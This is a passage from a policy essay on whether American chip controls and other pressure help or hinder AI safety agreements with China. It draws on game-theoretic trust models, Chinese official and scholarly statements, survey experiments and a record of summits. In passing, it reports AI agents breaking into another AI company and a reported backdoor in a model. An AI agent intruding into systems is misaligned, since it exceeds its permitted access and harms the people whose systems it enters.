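In this example, Beijing loses 4 (P − S) if it trusts Washington wrongly and gains 1 (R − T) if it trusts Washington rightly. The threshold is therefore 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, so a Chinese government that wanted only security would refuse even if it thought there was a 75 percent chance that Washington wanted the same.

The threshold, or how confident a state must be that the other will cooperate before it does so itself, depends heavily on S, its payoff if it is cheated. Yoder and Haynes illustrate the game with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which give a threshold of 0.5. If being cheated is catastrophic, with S at −9, the threshold rises to about 0.9. Jervis considers the fear of exploitation the strongest driver of the security dilemma, and gives the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb as an example. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States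 was far enough ahead to survive a Soviet lead on the bomb, while supporters thought catastrophe was all but certain if Moscow got it first. If Chinese leaders take literally Trump's remark that whoever wins super intelligence wins, they will think like the programme's supporters and need to be very sure of Washington before they accept limits.

Pressure can also lower the threshold, so the formula does not settle the argument against McGuire's wider lead. If American pressure makes an unrestrained race worse for China, so that P falls from 1 to 0, the threshold falls to 3/4. If racing became even worse for Beijing than being cheated, Beijing should accept limits even if it was certain that Washington would break them. Jervis similarly expects coercion to be ineffective in the short run unless it makes deadlock the worst outcome for the other side. He also expects it to be dangerous in the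 long run, because the other side will probably conclude that the coercer is aggressive.

But a larger American lead also makes being cheated worse for China. If S falls from −3 to −4 while P falls to 0, the threshold returns to 0.8 and Washington has gained nothing. Pressure therefore helps only if it reduces the value of racing by more than it reduces the value of being cheated, and if that gain outweighs whatever trust the pressure destroys.

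### What would Beijing learn from a new chip control?

Suppose Beijing starts with p at 0.85, just above the 0.8 it needs to accept an agreement, and Washington then imposes chip controls. Suppose also that 60 percent of security-seeking governments in Washington's position would impose them, and 90 percent of dominance-seeking ones would. Out of 1,000 possible governments, 850 are security-seekers, of which 510 impose controls, and 150 are dominance-seekers, of which 135 do. Of the 645 that impose controls, 510, or 79 percent, are security-seekers. Beijing therefore lowers p to 0.79 and refuses an agreement it would have accepted before the controls, even if Washington is in fact a security-seeker.

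A costly signal, meaning something a dominance-seeker would be much less willing to do than a security-seeker, can repair the damage. One example is opening an American data centre to Chinese inspectors. If half of security-seekers and a tenth of dominance-seekers would do this, p rises from 0.79 to 0.95. The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states are. Beijing should learn nothing from a friendly toast at a summit, because it carries no such risk.

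| Beijing's belief before | What Washington does | Share of security-seekers that would do it | Share of dominance-seekers that would do it | Beijing's belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Imposes controls | 60% | 90% | 0.79 |
| 0.79 | Makes a costly gesture | 50% | 10% | 0.95 |
| 0.85 | Imposes controls that either type would impose | 90% | 90% | 0.85 |
| 0.20 | Makes a costly gesture | 50% | 10% | 0.56 |

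Supporters of pressure have a good reply, which the third row illustrates. If any American government would restrict these chips, the restriction reveals nothing about this one's motives. That is fairly plausible for chips with obvious military uses. Even if the match were imperfect and only 85 percent of security-seekers would impose the controls, Beijing's belief that the United States is a security-seeker would fall only from 0.85 to 0.84. Broader controls are more likely to look like the work of a dominance-seeker. The November rule applies to computing power that Chinese companies rent anywhere in the world, which Beijing may find hard to attribute to military caution. But a security-seeker might well write the same rule to stop Chinese companies from evading its existing ones.

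The result also depends on the example starting Beijing close to the threshold. Controls this informative change its decision only if p begins between 0.80 and about 0.86. A more trusting government would still accept the agreement, and a less trusting one would have refused it even without the controls. Repeated controls could gradually lower a higher starting belief, although later restrictions probably reveal less than the first.

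Beijing may be nearer the last row of the table, since its officials complain bitterly about the controls. In that case, another control does little further harm to trust, and reassurance is difficult. One costly gesture raises p from 0.2 to only 0.56. A second, equally informative gesture would raise it to 0.86, but few presidents would make the second without getting anything for the first.

Yoder and Haynes tested whether people respond to costly signals in this way. They recruited 321 people, nearly all Purdue University undergraduates, and secretly gave each player the payoffs of either a security-seeker or a dominance-seeker. Each pair played two rounds. Players knew the chance that their partner was a security-seeker (one-third, one-half or two-thirds) and saw their partner's first move before making their own second move. The experimenters varied the money at stake in the first round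 from one-fifth to twice the amount at stake in the second.

Kydd's theory predicts that moderate first-round stakes work best, because dominance-seekers cooperate in order to cheat later if the stakes are too low, and security-seekers don't dare to cooperate if they are too high. The students' behavior roughly matched this prediction. At the lowest stakes, security-seekers made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was a security-seeker. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85 percent. Pairs of security-seekers cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

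Kydd argues that two security-seekers can always find a suitable signal to reassure each other, however little they trust each other at first. But students playing an experimental game cooperated much less than the theory predicts. When the chance of a trustworthy partner was one-third, pairs of security-seekers failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at moderate stakes. Students playing for about a dollar are a weak guide to Chinese leaders, who have advisers, intelligence services and far more to lose. Still, if people struggle to rebuild trust in a game designed to make it easy, one American gesture is unlikely to transform Beijing's view of the United States.

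These results also apply to MacCarthy's proposals. He would begin the AI dialogue by sharing information about risks, without expecting any agreement. That may be useful, but the United States would give up so little by doing it that even a government seeking dominance would do the same. His larger plan is for independent auditors to test all models against common standards for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of control, and to certify those that pass, including Chinese ones. A US government seeking dominance would be reluctant to give Chinese developers a fair route into the American market, so Beijing could learn more about US intentions from that offer.

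### Distrust, pride and self-reliance

Pressure can make an agreement less likely in three ways. It can lead Chinese leaders to distrust American motives, make concessions politically damaging for them, and encourage China to stop depending on American technology. These problems have different remedies.

Distrust has its effect through p. If distrust is the main obstacle, Washington can help by making gestures that require sacrifice or by limiting its controls to measures that any cautious government would take.

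Domestic politics can prevent an agreement even if Xi is confident that Washington is sincere. A leader who accepts limits straight after a public American threat may look weak to his officials, his generals and the Chinese public. Let k be the cost to him of appearing to give in. The threshold then becomes

(P − S + k) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

With the original payoffs and k = 0.5, the required level of trust rises from 0.8 to 0.9. With k = 1 it reaches 1, so nothing short of certainty is enough. More reassurance about American motives would not help much here, but Washington could help by making the demand in private or letting Beijing present the terms as its own idea. Having two names for the AI dialogue may also help, since neither president has to be seen attending the other's event.

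China's government is also less of a single actor than this algebra implies. In passages that Domsalla quotes, Jervis warns that leaders see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is, when it may result from shifting bargains inside the government. Pressure could strengthen the ministries that want to spend more on Chinese chips against the diplomats who want an agreement. It could also strengthen the diplomats, if they can argue that refusing to compromise has hurt China too much.

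A government or company can seek self-reliance without being distrustful or proud. Jervis observes that governments may resist even profitable interdependence because it gives others leverage over them. An export control shows Chinese companies that their American supplies can stop, and even a company with no interest in politics will look for another supplier. Similarly, MacCarthy thinks Washington will have difficulty persuading other countries to give up Chinese AI models entirely, now that it has shown it can cut off access to American ones.

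Chinese substitutes also weaken conditional coercion. In the earlier example, where Beijing believed that Washington would very likely lift the controls, complying spared it a harm of 7 and meant giving up something worth 4. If Chinese chips later halve the harm, complying spares it only 3.5, and Beijing refuses the same terms. Pressure might therefore win a concession this year but leave Washington with less leverage in five years. The size of this effect depends on how quickly Chinese chips replace American ones and how much of that replacement the controls caused. Beijing was funding a domestic chip industry well before Washington restricted AI chips, so the controls did not cause all of it.

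Timing may help tell these routes apart. Distrust and wounded pride should show up within weeks or months, in cancelled meetings or worse offers. Chinese self-reliance could weaken American leverage while the talks appear to be going well.

### What Triolo and Mallaby argue

Domino Theory quotes Triolo's objection that Anthropic does not explain, in its May policy paper, how deeper safety engagement would survive "sharper competitive denial". He also criticises public talk of theft and loopholes. Such talk could feed distrust, and it could also force Chinese officials who want to negotiate to explain why they are meeting people who accuse their country of theft.

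This is a fair criticism of Anthropic, because the company does not explain why Beijing would set the hostility aside. But much of the criticism is about wording, and Washington could enforce the same controls while describing them more politely. Beijing might mind them slightly less, mainly because negotiating would be less embarrassing. Polite language should not do much to change Beijing's view of American motives, though, because a country seeking dominance could easily use it too.

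Mallaby objects to the chip controls themselves, which he considers aggressive and ineffective. He suggests loosening them in exchange for a safety pact, a trade that makes sense if Beijing values the chips more than Washington values withholding them.

Dropping the controls is weaker as reassurance, because Mallaby's two premises are in tension. If the controls have failed, even a United States that wanted dominance might happily drop them, so Beijing would learn little from the move. If they work, dropping them would be a convincing gesture, but it would also make China stronger, and concessions of that kind are unwise under the deterrence model.

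The idea of helping a rival feel safer has a precedent. Jervis recalls that some American defence analysts around 1960 thought both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a less vulnerable Moscow would have less reason to fear cooperation. He admits that the United States would lose some power to coerce and that Moscow might feel secure enough to act against American interests. Mallaby's trade is riskier than what those analysts had in mind, because advanced chips can serve attack and defence equally well, whereas protecting missiles mainly helps a country survive an attack.

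### What if Beijing wants the advantage anyway?

The argument from distrust fails if Beijing would rather exploit American restraint than keep a bargain with a partner it trusted. If T were 3 and R were 2, racing would be better for Beijing whatever Washington did, so no value of p would lead it to restrain itself. In that case, pressure could not make an agreement less likely, because none was possible, and selling chips to win goodwill would only help China to race.

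This is the most serious objection to applying the spiral model to China, and Beijing's behaviour so far does not resolve it. A frightened government and an ambitious one would both complain about chip controls, attend talks and avoid binding limits. Hindsight may not settle the matter either. In a later essay, *Psychology and Security*, Jervis writes that he has given different answers over the years to whether each side's drive for security explained the Cold War. He still thinks that analysis of most foreign policy disputes should start by asking whether the hostility reflects real conflicts of interest or is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy.

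But even if China seeks dominance, as McGuire's camp fears, it could still want an incident channel or a rule against helping terrorists build biological weapons, because it would gain little by cheating on either. It would also buy Chinese chips if American supplies looked unreliable, so pressure could still erode American leverage.

Domsalla quotes Jervis's advice that people who debate policy should ask what the adversary could do that would count against their own view. One test is whether China continues cooperation that already serves its own safety when Washington adds a new control. If Beijing stopped using the incident channel, even though silence endangered Chinese hospitals and power stations too, that would be some evidence of fear or wounded pride. The evidence would be fairly weak, because an ambitious government might also walk out in the hope of getting the control lifted.

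A better test is how Beijing responds if the United States gives up something valuable without a prior bargain. If China seeks security, it should become more willing to accept burdensome obligations, such as letting outside evaluators test Chinese models before release or reporting a serious accident it could have hidden. If it seeks dominance, it should accept the gesture, offer warm words and ask for the next concession. Supporters of pressure should reconsider if Beijing takes on such obligations, and Mallaby's camp should reconsider if Beijing repeatedly offers only warm words and asks for more.

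Chips would be a poor choice for this test. A fearful China might take them and keep racing because it still felt behind, and Washington might have sold them only to please Nvidia. Opening an American data centre to inspection would be more informative, since it would give China little extra computing power and earn no American company any money. Washington would also have to ask for more than a token gesture in return. Some dominance-seekers in Yoder and Haynes's experiment cooperated when little was at stake so that they could cheat for more later, and a Chinese government seeking dominance could do the same.

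## What do Chinese statements and survey experiments show about how pressure is read?

Washington has not yet made the kind of sacrifice that would test Beijing's intentions, so the evidence on how China interprets American measures comes mostly from what Chinese officials and scholars say. They choose their words for effect, and some of them speak with far more authority than others. Survey experiments avoid the problem of statements made for effect, because researchers vary the foreign pressure and compare the answers. But the respondents are ordinary Chinese people, who do not decide which agreements China signs.

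### What officials have said

Xi's statements carry the most authority because every other official has to stay consistent with them. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that he then urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Beijing had already used that phrase about American export controls. *AI is humanity's common asset* (Global Times, 2025) reports that in January 2025 Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of overstretching national security and abusing export controls to suppress China.

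So Xi presented both dangerous AI and American restrictions as security problems. But according to the ministry's account, he named no country, and he did not make safety rules conditional on lifting the restrictions.

Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a formal statement of Beijing's position, backs testing of AI systems and human control over them, and opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. The Chinese text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), also calls for all countries to have equal rights, opportunities and rules in AI, and supports discussing an international governing body under the United Nations. American readers can easily cite only the half that supports their views. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), compiled by a group that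 wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, quotes a passage on using technology to prevent AI risks. Xi announced the initiative a day after the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, but such a text takes time to draft, so Beijing was probably objecting to the previous year's controls.

Guo's reply to Amodei on 14 September 2026 was sharper. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He had some grounds for reading the essay as hostile. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had called for continued restrictions on chip sales to China and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world.

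Guo sounded quite different a day later, when he was asked about warnings from American AI experts. He said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026). He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. He seems to have accepted the danger but objected to an American plan that treated China as part of that danger. By 28 September, after the presidents had agreed on a standing dialogue, he was describing exchanges with Washington as an important path to AI that benefits everyone, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports.

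China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, gave an interview to Newsweek the next day. He urged Americans not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and proposed that the two countries jointly install "guardrails and brakes", according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). He also argued that isolation is itself dangerous. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, he said, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, came to the rescue. China Review News' *謝鋒接受美媒採訪 詳解中美關係新定位* reports that he compared proper competition to athletics rather than boxing.

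Xie had already used the iron curtain image in May, before Trump's visit to Beijing, as Xinhua's *Interactions between heads of state provide irreplaceable strategic guidance for China-U.S. relations* shows. He used it again in June when speaking to American business leaders, according to TMTPost's *中国驻美大使：让人工智能成为中美合作的新疆域、人类创新发展的新阶梯* (2026). Between the first interview and the last, Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies and the presidents agreed to talk. Because Xie's phrase stayed the same throughout, it cannot show how a particular American measure affected Beijing's attitude.

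State media are less authoritative but often blunter. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, frequently signals official thinking. On 30 August it said that before any "substantive" talks, Washington must prove that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) also quotes its demand that the participants jointly draw the line between real security threats and "mere technological competition". Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, writes that the account's larger fear was that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise.

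Two newspapers went further after Amodei's essay. Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily described the American calls for a slowdown as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. China Daily also compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes both editorials. Trump rejected the slowdown too, which weakens the theory of a coordinated American plot. Before the September summit, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

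| Voice | Authority | On the danger of AI | On American motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Sets the line for everyone else | Keep AI under human control | Opposes "overstretching" national security |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Formal government position | Test AI systems and keep humans in control | Opposes monopolies and coercive measures |
| Foreign Ministry spokesman, September 2026 | Speaks for the government, often in reply to a question | Strengthen safeguards promptly | Condemns "fearmongering" and "confrontation" |
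| Ambassador Xie, May to September 2026 | Speaks for the government to Americans | Build guardrails and brakes together | Warns against an "iron curtain" |
| Yuyuan Tantian, August 2026 | Unofficial signal that leaders can disown | Audit companies in both countries | Suspects that safety talks are containment |
| Global Times and China Daily, September 2026 | Editorial opinion in state media | Excluding China makes loss of control likelier | "Cold War playbook", "coordinated play" |

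Less authoritative Chinese sources tend to use harsher language, so someone who follows the editorials will probably think Beijing is more hostile to safety agreements than it is. But China's top leaders also complain about containment, a complaint that predates the present talks.

### Xiao Qian and other scholars

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) contains the most developed Chinese argument about pressure and talks. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published the article on 3 September, three weeks before the Washington summit.

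Xiao first notes that both governments are paying attention to AI safety. Trump issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security in June, and Xi devoted one of the four parts of his Shanghai speech to AI safety. But each government has also taken measures that the other sees as hostile. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model close to the American frontier, people in Washington accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. American officials restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters. A Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao fears a cycle of escalation that could undermine the dialogue. This is the spiral Jervis describes, though she doesn't use his term.

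Xiao thinks both governments contradict themselves. Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat. Beijing asks for substantive technical talks but has published no clear agenda for them, so the Americans have shaped much of the discussion. Such direct criticism of Beijing is unusual from a scholar at a leading state university. She made it in the American magazine *Foreign Policy*. The editor's note introducing the Chinese version, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026), summarises her case for dialogue but doesn't mention the criticism.

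She considers the main obstacles political, because experts from both countries already discuss many of these risks in unofficial meetings. To build a minimum of mutual confidence, she says, governments should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue", talk less about AI as a contest, and protect technical exchange. Scientists should be able to take part without fearing trouble over their next visa. The talks could then begin with misuse by criminals and terrorists, and move on to testing methods, incident reporting and named contact points for emergencies.

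Xiao does not ask Washington to lift any control, so she evidently thinks talks could make progress with the existing ones in place. Her emphasis on timing suggests that the problem is partly embarrassment, because Chinese officials would have to explain why they are meeting people who have just penalised Chinese companies. Distrust alone would hardly make the date matter, since Beijing can learn as much about American motives from a control imposed in June as from the same control imposed a week before a September meeting. Her proposal would lower k, the harm to Beijing of appearing to give in, more than it would raise p, Beijing's confidence that Washington wants only security.

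A quiet period of 30 days before each round would be difficult in practice. The governments planned rounds in September and November, and if they kept to one every two months, the quiet periods would rule out new controls for about half the year. American officials might also save up restrictions and issue them as soon as each round ended. Washington would find a shorter pause, or advance warning of a coming rule, easier to accept.

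Other scholars are warier. Wu Xinbo, who heads the Institute of International Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told a security forum in Beijing in mid-September that Washington might be using AI dialogue as another way to delay China, which "must be very careful". But he did not recommend refusing dialogue. UDN's *陸學者：美欲AI對話 拖延中國發展* also reports him saying that the two countries should consider a set of rules, since they hold about nine-tenths of the world's AI capability.

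*中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, an article for Chinese readers, takes a similar position. Its author, Li Yan, directs technology and cybersecurity research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent state think tank. She thinks it significant that the two governments are talking at all, and suggests they notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios. But she says practical cooperation depends partly on whether Washington gives up zero-sum thinking, and she counts cutting supply chains as malign competition.

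None of these scholars seems to feel the fear of the American lead that McGuire hopes to produce. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written by three research assistants there, offers one of the few detailed Chinese readings of Bessent's claim that the United States could negotiate because it was ahead. They took the claim as a way of showing that Washington had not raised AI out of weakness. They also thought American officials had, for the first time, publicly treated China as a peer they had to include. But they questioned the lead, citing a benchmark on which the best American model beat the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent.

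If Chinese officials think the same way, boasting about the lead has neither frightened Beijing nor humiliated it much. McGuire could reply that he would expect this while the gap is so small. The Fudan article also gives the other camp some support, because it calls chips the most easily verified test of sincerity in the AI dialogue. But its authors are junior, and Xiao, who is more senior, asks for much less.

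### Arms control as a "struggle"

McGuire claims that Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a struggle. If he is right, they would distrust a limit on AI no matter who proposed it, even if the United States took a friendlier or quieter approach.

The claim comes from McGuire's summary of these strategists, so it is second-hand evidence from a participant in the dispute. The word "struggle" may also sound more belligerent in English than in Chinese. The Communist Party routinely speaks of the struggle against corruption, and a Chinese official who calls negotiations a struggle may mean only that each country pursues its own interests in them, a view many American negotiators would share.

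In *Learning versus Adaptation* (1996), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston examined China's growing participation in arms control during the 1980s and 1990s. He concluded that Beijing had mostly adapted its tactics without coming to believe that mutual restraint would make it safer. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), links China's recent nuclear expansion to a belief that the United States is fundamentally hostile and that a larger arsenal would make Washington accept China's rise. On his account, perceived pressure led Beijing to build weapons rather than seek limits on them.

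But suspicion has not always kept China out of agreements. In 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after carrying out 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. Neither country has ratified it, but China accepted, at least by signature, a limit that favoured a rival with far more test data. The treaty applied to everyone and was negotiated multilaterally, which is also the form Beijing prefers for AI agreements. A bilateral cap designed in Washington would be harder for China to accept.

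If McGuire describes the military view correctly, it makes verified limits on development less likely than talks or an incident channel. That view does not show how much weight Xi gives the strategists. China's diplomats have their own reasons to want agreements, and nobody outside the leadership knows how disputes between the two groups end.

### Belief, tactic or message for home?

When Chinese officials say that American safety proposals are containment in disguise, they may believe it. They may also be bargaining, to make Washington feel it must offer something before talks can succeed. Or they may be speaking to people at home, who expect their government to stand up to the Americans. These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different American policies. The United States could address distrust with gestures that involve a real sacrifice, and spare Chinese officials embarrassment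 at home by making its demands in private, but both would be wasted on a bargaining tactic.

Documents that Chinese institutions produce for their own use are helpful evidence because they win no concessions from Americans. The best known is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to AI risks and technical standards from two organisations under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment compared its first two versions in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. He found the 2024 version very general, with little on the risks that Americans usually mean by AI safety. Framework 2.0, published in 2025, gave more space to misuse, loss of human control and job losses.

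Sheehan then asked people involved what the change meant. They told him these dangers were on the agenda, but they did not yet know what they thought about them. He says some groups in the system push for attention to AI safety, and the leadership sometimes listens. For example, Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of China's more safety-minded institutions, heads a new working group on safety standards. The Carnegie Endowment similarly attributes China's AI safety institute to policy entrepreneurs who had long warned of catastrophic risk.

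Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026, the same day that Guo accused Amodei's camp of fearmongering. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* reports that the new version echoes some of Silicon Valley's fears about AI systems that improve themselves. The accusation is hard to take at face value, because officials were publicly dismissing American warnings while their colleagues wrote similar ones into Chinese guidance. The frameworks are not aimed only at a domestic audience, since Guo himself told foreign reporters about the new version, but Chinese television viewers have heard the same concern. On a Shanghai channel in August, Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, discussed self-improving AI, red lines and brakes, according to Yicai's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026).

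This evidence makes it unlikely that Beijing's interest in safety is only a performance to get chips. It does not show whether officials sincerely see American proposals as containment, because a government can worry about runaway AI and still exaggerate its grievances. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the technology analyst Kendra Schaefer reconciles the worry with the grievances by arguing that China takes the risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

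The timing of the complaints is better evidence of whether the grievance is sincere. Guo accused Washington of suppression in January 2025. A month later, after a summit in Paris, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying complained in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025) that some countries wanted to shut down platforms for cooperation. The official AI dialogue was then at a standstill, so neither could have been seeking more concessions in return for joining an imminent round of talks. They may still have wanted the controls lifted, but that would not make their complaints insincere.

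Beijing's treatment of chips does not fit well with the bargaining reading, which McGuire favours. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, points out that Chinese regulators were stopping their own companies from buying Nvidia chips because they worried about giving Washington leverage. A government that invented the containment story to obtain American chips would presumably take them when offered. Refusing them hinders Chinese developers, so it is better evidence of fear than any speech. However, officials may also have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers' sales.

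Bargaining explains Yuyuan Tantian's August post better. The account announced its condition three and a half weeks before a summit, and Beijing held an AI session with the Americans in September although Washington had apparently not met it, so the condition looks like an opening position. The account demanded equal audits, not chips, so if this was a tactic, Beijing wanted standing and reciprocity at least as much as hardware. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, likewise sees a desire for an equal seat in setting standards.

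The idea that these statements were meant for a domestic audience explains the tone of the newspapers, and perhaps why Guo moved so quickly from talking about fearmongering to talking about safeguards. It explains Xie's interviews less well, since he repeated the complaint directly to American businesspeople and readers of Newsweek. But Chinese outlets also reported his remarks, so he could have been addressing both audiences.

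The evidence suggests that many Chinese officials and scholars sincerely believe Washington would use safety rules to hold China back, and that they bring this up when it is useful. The belief is understandable, since American officials say openly that they intend to stay ahead, and Amodei proposed safety cooperation and chip controls in the same essay.

When Chinese leaders formed this belief matters as much to the argument about pressure as whether they sincerely hold it. Beijing was already objecting to coercive measures in 2023. If its leaders had decided by then that American motives were hostile, another control in 2026 can have done little to change their minds. That would support the view in McGuire's camp that each new restriction does little further harm, but also the view in Triolo's that the trust needed for verified limits would be hard to win.

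Some of China's resistance may have nothing to do with American motives. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that Chinese policymakers worry more about deepfakes, political dissent and children's dependence on chatbots than about superhuman AI. They think runaway self-improvement is a long way off, so they see little reason to slow down. In the algebra of agreements, V, the value of reduced danger, is small for them. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes widespread confidence that the state could shut down a rogue system and arrest those responsible.

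Chan says one reason for this calm is that Chinese developers have limited computing power and therefore progress more slowly, so the danger looks remote to them. If he is right, the controls reduce Beijing's interest in an agreement even if nobody there takes offence at them. The effect may not last. According to Sheehan, Anthropic's Mythos, a model powerful enough to alarm governments about cyberattacks, left some Chinese officials "pretty shook", while others regarded it as a familiar cyber problem. A frightening American model could therefore raise V, which no American argument has managed to do.

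### What the survey experiments found

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of how a dispute is described, which statements cannot. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read slightly different descriptions of a dispute, then compare the groups' answers. Because the assignment is random, they can attribute any systematic difference to the wording.

For *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran matching experiments on members of the public in China and the United States. People in both countries reasoned as the security dilemma implies. Asking them to consider a dispute from the other country's perspective did less to make them conciliatory than scholars had expected, and it could backfire when they saw the other country's goals as a threat to their own.

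That is a warning to both American camps. It suggests that Chinese suspicion of "defensive" measures is a normal reaction that Americans share, so Beijing's complaints are poor evidence of guilt. It also casts doubt on the hope that each side would relax if it understood the other, because a Chinese official who considers the American point of view may conclude that the Americans mean exactly what they say about winning.

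Allan Dafoe, Samuel Liu, Brian O'Keefe and Jessica Chen Weiss studied pressure more directly in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (2022), surveying Chinese citizens about foreign military actions in the disputed waters of the East and South China Seas. If such actions deterred the public, they would make people more cautious. The researchers instead found evidence of provocation, with foreign actions increasing the public's resolve, which is the first step in Jervis's spiral.

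Anger need not prevent a compromise that leaders can explain well. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Quek and Johnston described to Chinese respondents a crisis over disputed islands in which their government backed down for different reasons. Approval of the government was higher when leaders appealed to China's peaceful identity, pointed to the economic costs of conflict, accepted United Nations mediation or used economic sanctions instead of force. Backing down in response to an American military threat did not have this effect.

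Applied to AI, this result supports Xiao's advice about timing. Xi could defend the same testing agreement much more easily as a Chinese contribution to world safety than as a concession made in return for relief from American controls. The result may also help explain why Beijing insists on the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance, although China's wish for support from developing countries would be enough to explain this.

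Weiss and Dafoe's *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019) found that leaders have even more room to maneuver. Chinese respondents disapproved more when their government did nothing after explicitly threatening force. But they approved of vague threats that came to nothing, and they accepted restraint more readily when the government promised future success. Beijing can therefore denounce a chip rule in general terms, take no serious action and still gain public approval. Such a denunciation probably doesn't mean that talks are about to collapse.

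### How well does public opinion stand in for leaders' views?

The experiments concern islands and warships, which Chinese people learn about at school and see on the news. A licensing rule for rented computing power is technical and causes no deaths, so it would probably provoke the public much less. The experiments are better evidence of which way people react than of how strongly they would react to export controls.

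Leaders also differ from survey respondents in having intelligence reports, years of dealing with Washington and no general election to face, but this doesn't mean they think in an entirely different way. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists had exaggerated the differences between the two groups. Studies of this sort rely heavily on elites in democracies, so they are only moderate evidence that the Politburo thinks like the Chinese public. Gewirtz, who has dealt with Chinese officials, describes a leadership more given to worst-case planning than any other he can think of, which if anything would make it quicker than the public to suspect a trap.

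Public opinion can affect Beijing's decisions even if leaders do not share it, because they do not want to look weak. But they also shape that opinion. When state newspapers call a safety plan a Cold War playbook, they make it more embarrassing for Xi to accept anything similar, so his own propaganda system raises k. The embarrassment was evidently manageable in September 2026, when Xi agreed to the standing dialogue and the incident channel within two weeks of those editorials. The Foreign Ministry presented the dialogue as part of a relationship based on respect. Limits on Chinese development would be much harder to present that way.

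## What did Beijing agree to in AI talks as American pressure rose and fell?

Between November 2023 and November 2026, Beijing agreed to something on AI at five meetings between Xi and an American president. Washington raised pressure shortly before some of these meetings and eased it before at least one, so they offer a rough test of the two theories. The table lists the five meetings, a working session in Geneva and the gap in 2025. Its last column uses the ladder of agreements: talks (1), an incident channel (2), a statement on human control (3), shared testing practices (4) and verified limits (5).

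| Date and place | Pressure or relief beforehand | Who asked | What Beijing accepted | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Woodside | Washington tightened its chip controls in October | Washington | Government talks on AI | 1 |
| May 2024, Geneva | Washington cut more of Huawei's supplies a week earlier and raised tariffs on the day | Both, following up Woodside | One session, no joint statement | 1 |
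| November 2024, Lima | Existing controls stayed in place | Washington | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | 3, for one decision |
| 2025 | Washington tightened, then eased | Nobody in Washington | Nothing | None |
| May 2026, Beijing | Trade truce since October 2025, H200 sales approved in January | Washington | A new government dialogue | 1 |
| September 2026, New York and Washington | A summer of distillation accusations and talk of sanctions | Washington | A standing dialogue and an incident channel | 1, and 2 on paper |
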